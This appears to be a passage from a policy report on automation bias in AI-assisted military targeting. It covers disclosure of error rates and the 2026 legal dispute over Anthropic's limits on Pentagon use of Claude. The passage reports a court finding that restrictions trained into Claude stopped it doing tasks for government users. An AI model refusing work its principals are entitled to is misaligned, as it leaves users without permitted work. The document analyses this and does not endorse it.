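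Showing people a model's confidence as they make each decision can also fail to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists a model's probability for each possible finding in a chest X-ray. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on much the same evidence. Targeting officers could similarly double-count evidence if they treat a model's nomination and the drone image behind it as two separate reasons to strike.

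Training in AI did not fully protect doctors from a language model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of AI training. One group received correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 85 percent and the second 73 percent. Part of this gap exists because the second group had correct advice on fewer cases, so the trial does not show how many correct diagnoses the errors overturned. It also did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones.

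Unlike a rifle-mounted aid, a language model produces prose that can suggest a level of confidence nobody has measured. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, people judged its accuracy better. A targeting display could use such wording, but only if someone had checked that the model's estimates were accurate on military tasks.

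### The official, the commander and the operator

In all these experiments, participants judged one case at a time, in the operator's position or close to it. An operator with seconds to decide cannot work through a disclosure sheet, so the findings on short statements and displays are the most useful for operators. Those findings support showing a current error rate as part of the target's symbol.

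A commander can use error rates to decide which nominations get a second check, even if the operators don't notice the rates. Suppose an aid makes 100 nominations by day, of which 12 are wrong, and 100 at night, of which 37 are wrong. A second analyst has time to check 100 of the 200 and catches 60 percent of the mistakes in those. About 34 wrong nominations get through if the commander doesn't know the rates and splits the checks evenly between day and night, compared with about 27 if all the checks go to the night nominations. This improvement doesn't require the operators to become less biased, as long as they follow the commander's rule for assigning checks.

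The evidence that such rules matter comes more from accidents than from experiments. In 2003 US Patriot batteries killed three people in two friendly-fire accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. By contrast, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on Army and Navy air defence cases, among others, to recommend changes to training, design and organisational processes. Such case studies can show how a rule contributed to a disaster, but not how often a better-informed commander would have chosen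 a different rule.

A procurement official has weeks to read a disclosure and can ask questions or order a test, so noticing what a seller has left out matters more than reacting quickly. The nearest evidence comes from Jin, Luca and Martin, who found that players were too trusting when information was withheld. Those players were not buying weapons, and an official with a team of testers might do better than they did, while one who has already promised to deliver a system by a certain date might do worse.

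### From the laboratory to a war

People in these experiments had little to lose. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course for completing the survey, and a wrong answer could not kill anyone. Real danger might make operators check an aid more carefully, or leave them too frightened or busy to check it.

Students can also be poor substitutes for soldiers. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 students with 29 special-operations personnel on the same simulated convoy task and found that the two groups perceived the situation differently and made different decisions. Realistic tests with soldiers tend to be small. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired M16 rifles on a range with an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. The experiment varied visibility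 and the aid's reliability, but it did not compare soldiers who were told the reliability with soldiers who were not.

Most of the military experiments also used aids that a single error rate could describe fairly well. A frontier model might need 50 or more, and a person who can use one rate may be unable to use that many. A display could select the relevant rate automatically, but if it selected the wrong one, operators would rely on a precise but misleading figure.

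None of these experiments compares disclosure with a prohibition. Researchers could test this directly by giving officers a targeting aid that is much less accurate at night and dividing them into three groups. One group would get no information about the aid, another would see its error rates by day and night, and the third would be forbidden to use it at night. Researchers would have to count missed targets as well as wrong strikes, because officers barred from using the aid at night might avoid its mistakes but find fewer real targets.

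A few hundred officers could be enough for such a test. Suppose officers who don't know the system's error rate approve the wrong target in 10 percent of decisions, and telling them the rate cuts this to 7 percent. Researchers would need about 1,350 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each officer made 50 decisions, and decisions by the same officer were slightly correlated (*ρ* = 0.05), they would need about 93 officers per group, or 280 across three groups. For comparison, Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets from a single course.

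## The record of use prohibitions in military AI contracts

No experiment has compared use prohibitions with disclosure, so the best evidence about prohibitions comes from AI companies that adopted them. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all removed or narrowed their limits on military use between 2018 and 2025. Anthropic kept two limits, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded it for refusing to drop them.

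### Four companies relax their policies

Google adopted its limits after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles still allowed other work with armed forces, such as cybersecurity and training. Google let its Maven contract lapse, but other companies, including Palantir, continued the project. In February 2025 Google removed the list of banned applications, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons.

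OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The rewritten policy still prohibited users from developing weapons, but it no longer excluded armed forces as customers. That December, OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril on defenses against drones.

Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models also forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not take the model back. Within days it announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American agencies, which tend to respect licences, more than Chinese ones.

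Anthropic's general policy barred people from using Claude to design or use weapons. In June 2024 the company announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon users also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The policy still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

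All these limits were voluntary commitments, so the companies could withdraw them without anyone's approval. A rule that a company can drop when a large customer objects protects the public less than one that only a legislature can change.

### The any-lawful-use instruction

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It signed Anthropic's two-year agreement with both restrictions in force. The Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. At that stage, it apparently did not regard the restrictions as a security problem.

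The two sides fell out that autumn while negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exceptions. In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an any-lawful-use clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

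Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude would be a danger to national security under the first and essential under the second.

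### A claim about reliability, enforced as a ban

Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare mainly by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given how serious a mistake could be. In a 15 January email to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic was disclosing a limit on what its models could do, but it enforced that limit by prohibiting the use.

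The court's account of the emails mentions training and testing but gives no error rates, such as how often Claude chose a wrong target in any test or how trained officers compared. It also doesn't include the error rate Anthropic would have accepted. Anthropic may have sent figures that the judge left out, and the Pentagon had results from its own trials.

Stating an error rate could have changed the negotiation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic had said Claude wrongly marked 6 percent of civilian vehicles as military, and that it would lift the ban once the rate fell below 0.5 percent. The two sides could then have argued about the test, and the Pentagon would have known what evidence would end the ban. By the rule of three, 600 independent trials without an error would have been enough. Anthropic would also have taken a risk, because a test might have shown that officers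 made more mistakes than Claude.

Anthropic had a possible excuse for giving no figure, because it could not see the Pentagon's data and may never have had access to a Claude-based weapon to test. If so, the honest disclosure would have been that nobody had tested this use, and the lack of testing is a good reason not to start with live weapons.

The ban on surveillance depended less on reliability. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a failure that a test could measure. But he also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can already buy phone-location records from data brokers, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. A more accurate model would make this problem worse, so the objection would remain however low the error rate was.

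### The ban, and OpenAI's agreement

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that boycott.

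OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'*). OpenAI said that its technology would not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make certain other high-stakes decisions automatically. The agreement could still allow all lawful purposes because it tied these limits largely to existing rules. For example, the clause on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

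That clause gives the Pentagon more room than Anthropic's ban would have, because Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to choose their own targets. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at the time, which would prevent the Pentagon from loosening the limit just by rewriting its policy. Days later, after criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

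OpenAI relied more heavily on technical safeguards. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and have security-cleared employees involved. Running only in the cloud limits use in weapons, because a drone that loses its data link also loses the model, but a drone with a working link could still use it. Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the court quotes from a news report. Outsiders have no test results to help them judge that criticism.

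### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so two courts could reach opposite results without directly contradicting each other.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
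| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late 2026 | Struck down; appeal expected | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin's March injunction also blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. The government appealed, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

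Lin's August ruling rested partly on free speech. The Pentagon justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also noted that the two sides had kept talking. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

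Lin read Section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insisted on a contract term. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that the government had told her the designation was fairly narrow, so contractors could, for instance, still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

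The 2018 act's definition is broader and includes the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave three main reasons for upholding the exclusion: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

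Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes more of the opinion. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defense. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's possible uses of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deception or subversion and did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

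The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, and the reason matters for disclosure as well as for use prohibitions. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. On that view, a developer that accepts the term can warn publicly that its model is unreliable and remain a supplier. If Lin is right that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its criticism, developers have reason to soften such warnings or keep them private.

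On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are thin evidence for a forecast. The court had apparently not yet decided on the petition when Morse's article came out on 20 November, and the exclusion remained in force.

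### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of force or refuse to fund it, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's executives. A company allowed to forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid support for a particular war. Speaking for the Justice Department after the April ruling, Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

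Commanders also have a practical need to know in advance what their equipment will do, and the meaning of "lethal autonomous warfare" is open to dispute. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone can approve it. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would not have worked during a missile attack.

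The judges in the majority shared this worry. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Unpredictability is also a main reason not to let a model fire weapons on its own. The judges treated it as a reason to distrust the supplier that had raised the problem, although the same concern applies to that supplier's replacements. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

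Anthropic can reply that it never tried to decide how the military fights. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, said so openly, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A manufacturer may refuse to sell a component for a use that the component cannot safely perform, and the buyer can shop elsewhere. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but objected to the penalties it added.

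Anthropic can also question how much a promise of lawful use protects anyone, because such a promise depends a good deal on the buyer's own policy. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the main rules are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change. This supports asking Congress for a statute more than letting each vendor write its own rules, but Congress had passed none when the Pentagon wanted the contract signed.

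Katsas left the choice to the elected branches, concluding that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). To do that well, they need to know how large the risks are, and a ruling about who may decide does not provide that information.

### Uses outside the two exceptions

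Anthropic's exceptions did not restrict most military work. Media reports in the court record linked Claude to the operation on 3 January 2026 in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation, and the Pentagon treated the question as a sign that the company might interfere. Before the Pentagon imposed the ban, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

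The war against Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still allowed to use Claude. Commanders reportedly used it through Maven to generate and rank targets. Accounts of its role differ, but the military said people made the final decisions. If they did, this use was decision support rather than lethal autonomous warfare, so Anthropic's policy allowed it.

The distinction may have protected few people, because hurried reviewers can let through nearly as many wrong targets as an autonomous weapon would hit. Anthropic's policy banned the weapon and permitted the hurried review. Over the campaign's 13,000 strikes, an error rate of just 1 percent would have meant 130 wrong ones. (The actual rate is not public.)

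A stricter policy could have covered this by requiring a minimum time for each review or a maximum error rate after review. But Anthropic could not have checked compliance with either requirement, and the Pentagon would have had stronger grounds to complain that a vendor was running its operations.

In September 2026 senators asked for an investigation of AI errors. Their request suggests that they suspected mistakes, but it does not establish that AI caused any. Even if investigators eventually blame a model's recommendation for the strike on the school in Minab, neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have prevented the strike if an officer approved the target.

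### What a vendor can check on a classified network

Because Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, it could learn of a breach only from a customer, a leak or the press. Asking about use was also risky, since Michael listed the executive's question about an overseas operation among the reasons for the designation. The record did not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, that it was moral or that Claude could do the task. A careful supplier should often ask whether its model can do the task.

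Access to the prompts would not have solved the problem. A log might show that a user asked Claude to sort vehicles into military and civilian, but not whether an officer then looked at each one or a launcher fired automatically. To detect lethal autonomous warfare, an auditor would have to compare the model's records with the weapon's, and the Pentagon is unlikely to give a vendor both. A government inspector with a security clearance could make that comparison and tell the vendor only whether its terms had been broken.

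OpenAI's cloud arrangement should let it see or block more than Anthropic could. That makes its promises easier to check, but it also gives OpenAI the kind of control the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model in use. The D.C. Circuit thought this was not enough because Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

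Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, a supplier with live filters could pose at least as great a risk of denying service as Anthropic. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's filters and has not publicly objected to them, but it had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years before rejecting them. Henderson similarly said that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

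### What the prohibitions changed

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's two exceptions stopped a use that the Pentagon had planned. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the ban on autonomous warfare blocked nothing at the time, and the dispute was over principle. But plans can change, and seven months later Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. By then Anthropic had no contract through which to impose limits.

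The clearest effect was that work moved to other companies, both in Maven and on the most classified networks. By May, the Pentagon had eight approved suppliers of frontier models for those networks. Hegseth's memo covers all AI contracts, so these companies' agreements presumably include the any-lawful-use clause. Nobody has published error rates for Claude and its replacements on the same targeting task, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made strikes safer or more dangerous.

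Other companies also learned what a refusal can cost. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's value. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April and called Anthropic's potential losses a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller company might not survive such losses, so it would have good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon proposed.

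The dispute brought the terms of military AI contracts into public view. Most of what outsiders know about how Claude ran on classified systems comes from sworn statements in these cases. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and one filed in support of the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired officers, industry groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that in October the former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request for a rehearing. The briefs show that concern extended beyond the company, but the people who file them are not a representative sample of the public.

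Congress also took up the questions that Anthropic had tried to settle by contract. Three months after the ban, S. 4656 proposed limits on autonomous weapons and on profiling Americans, similar to Anthropic's exceptions. The HALO Act followed within a week. The dispute probably helped prompt both bills, though lawmakers had proposed limits on autonomous weapons before. Either bill would bind the Pentagon regardless of which model it bought, but neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.
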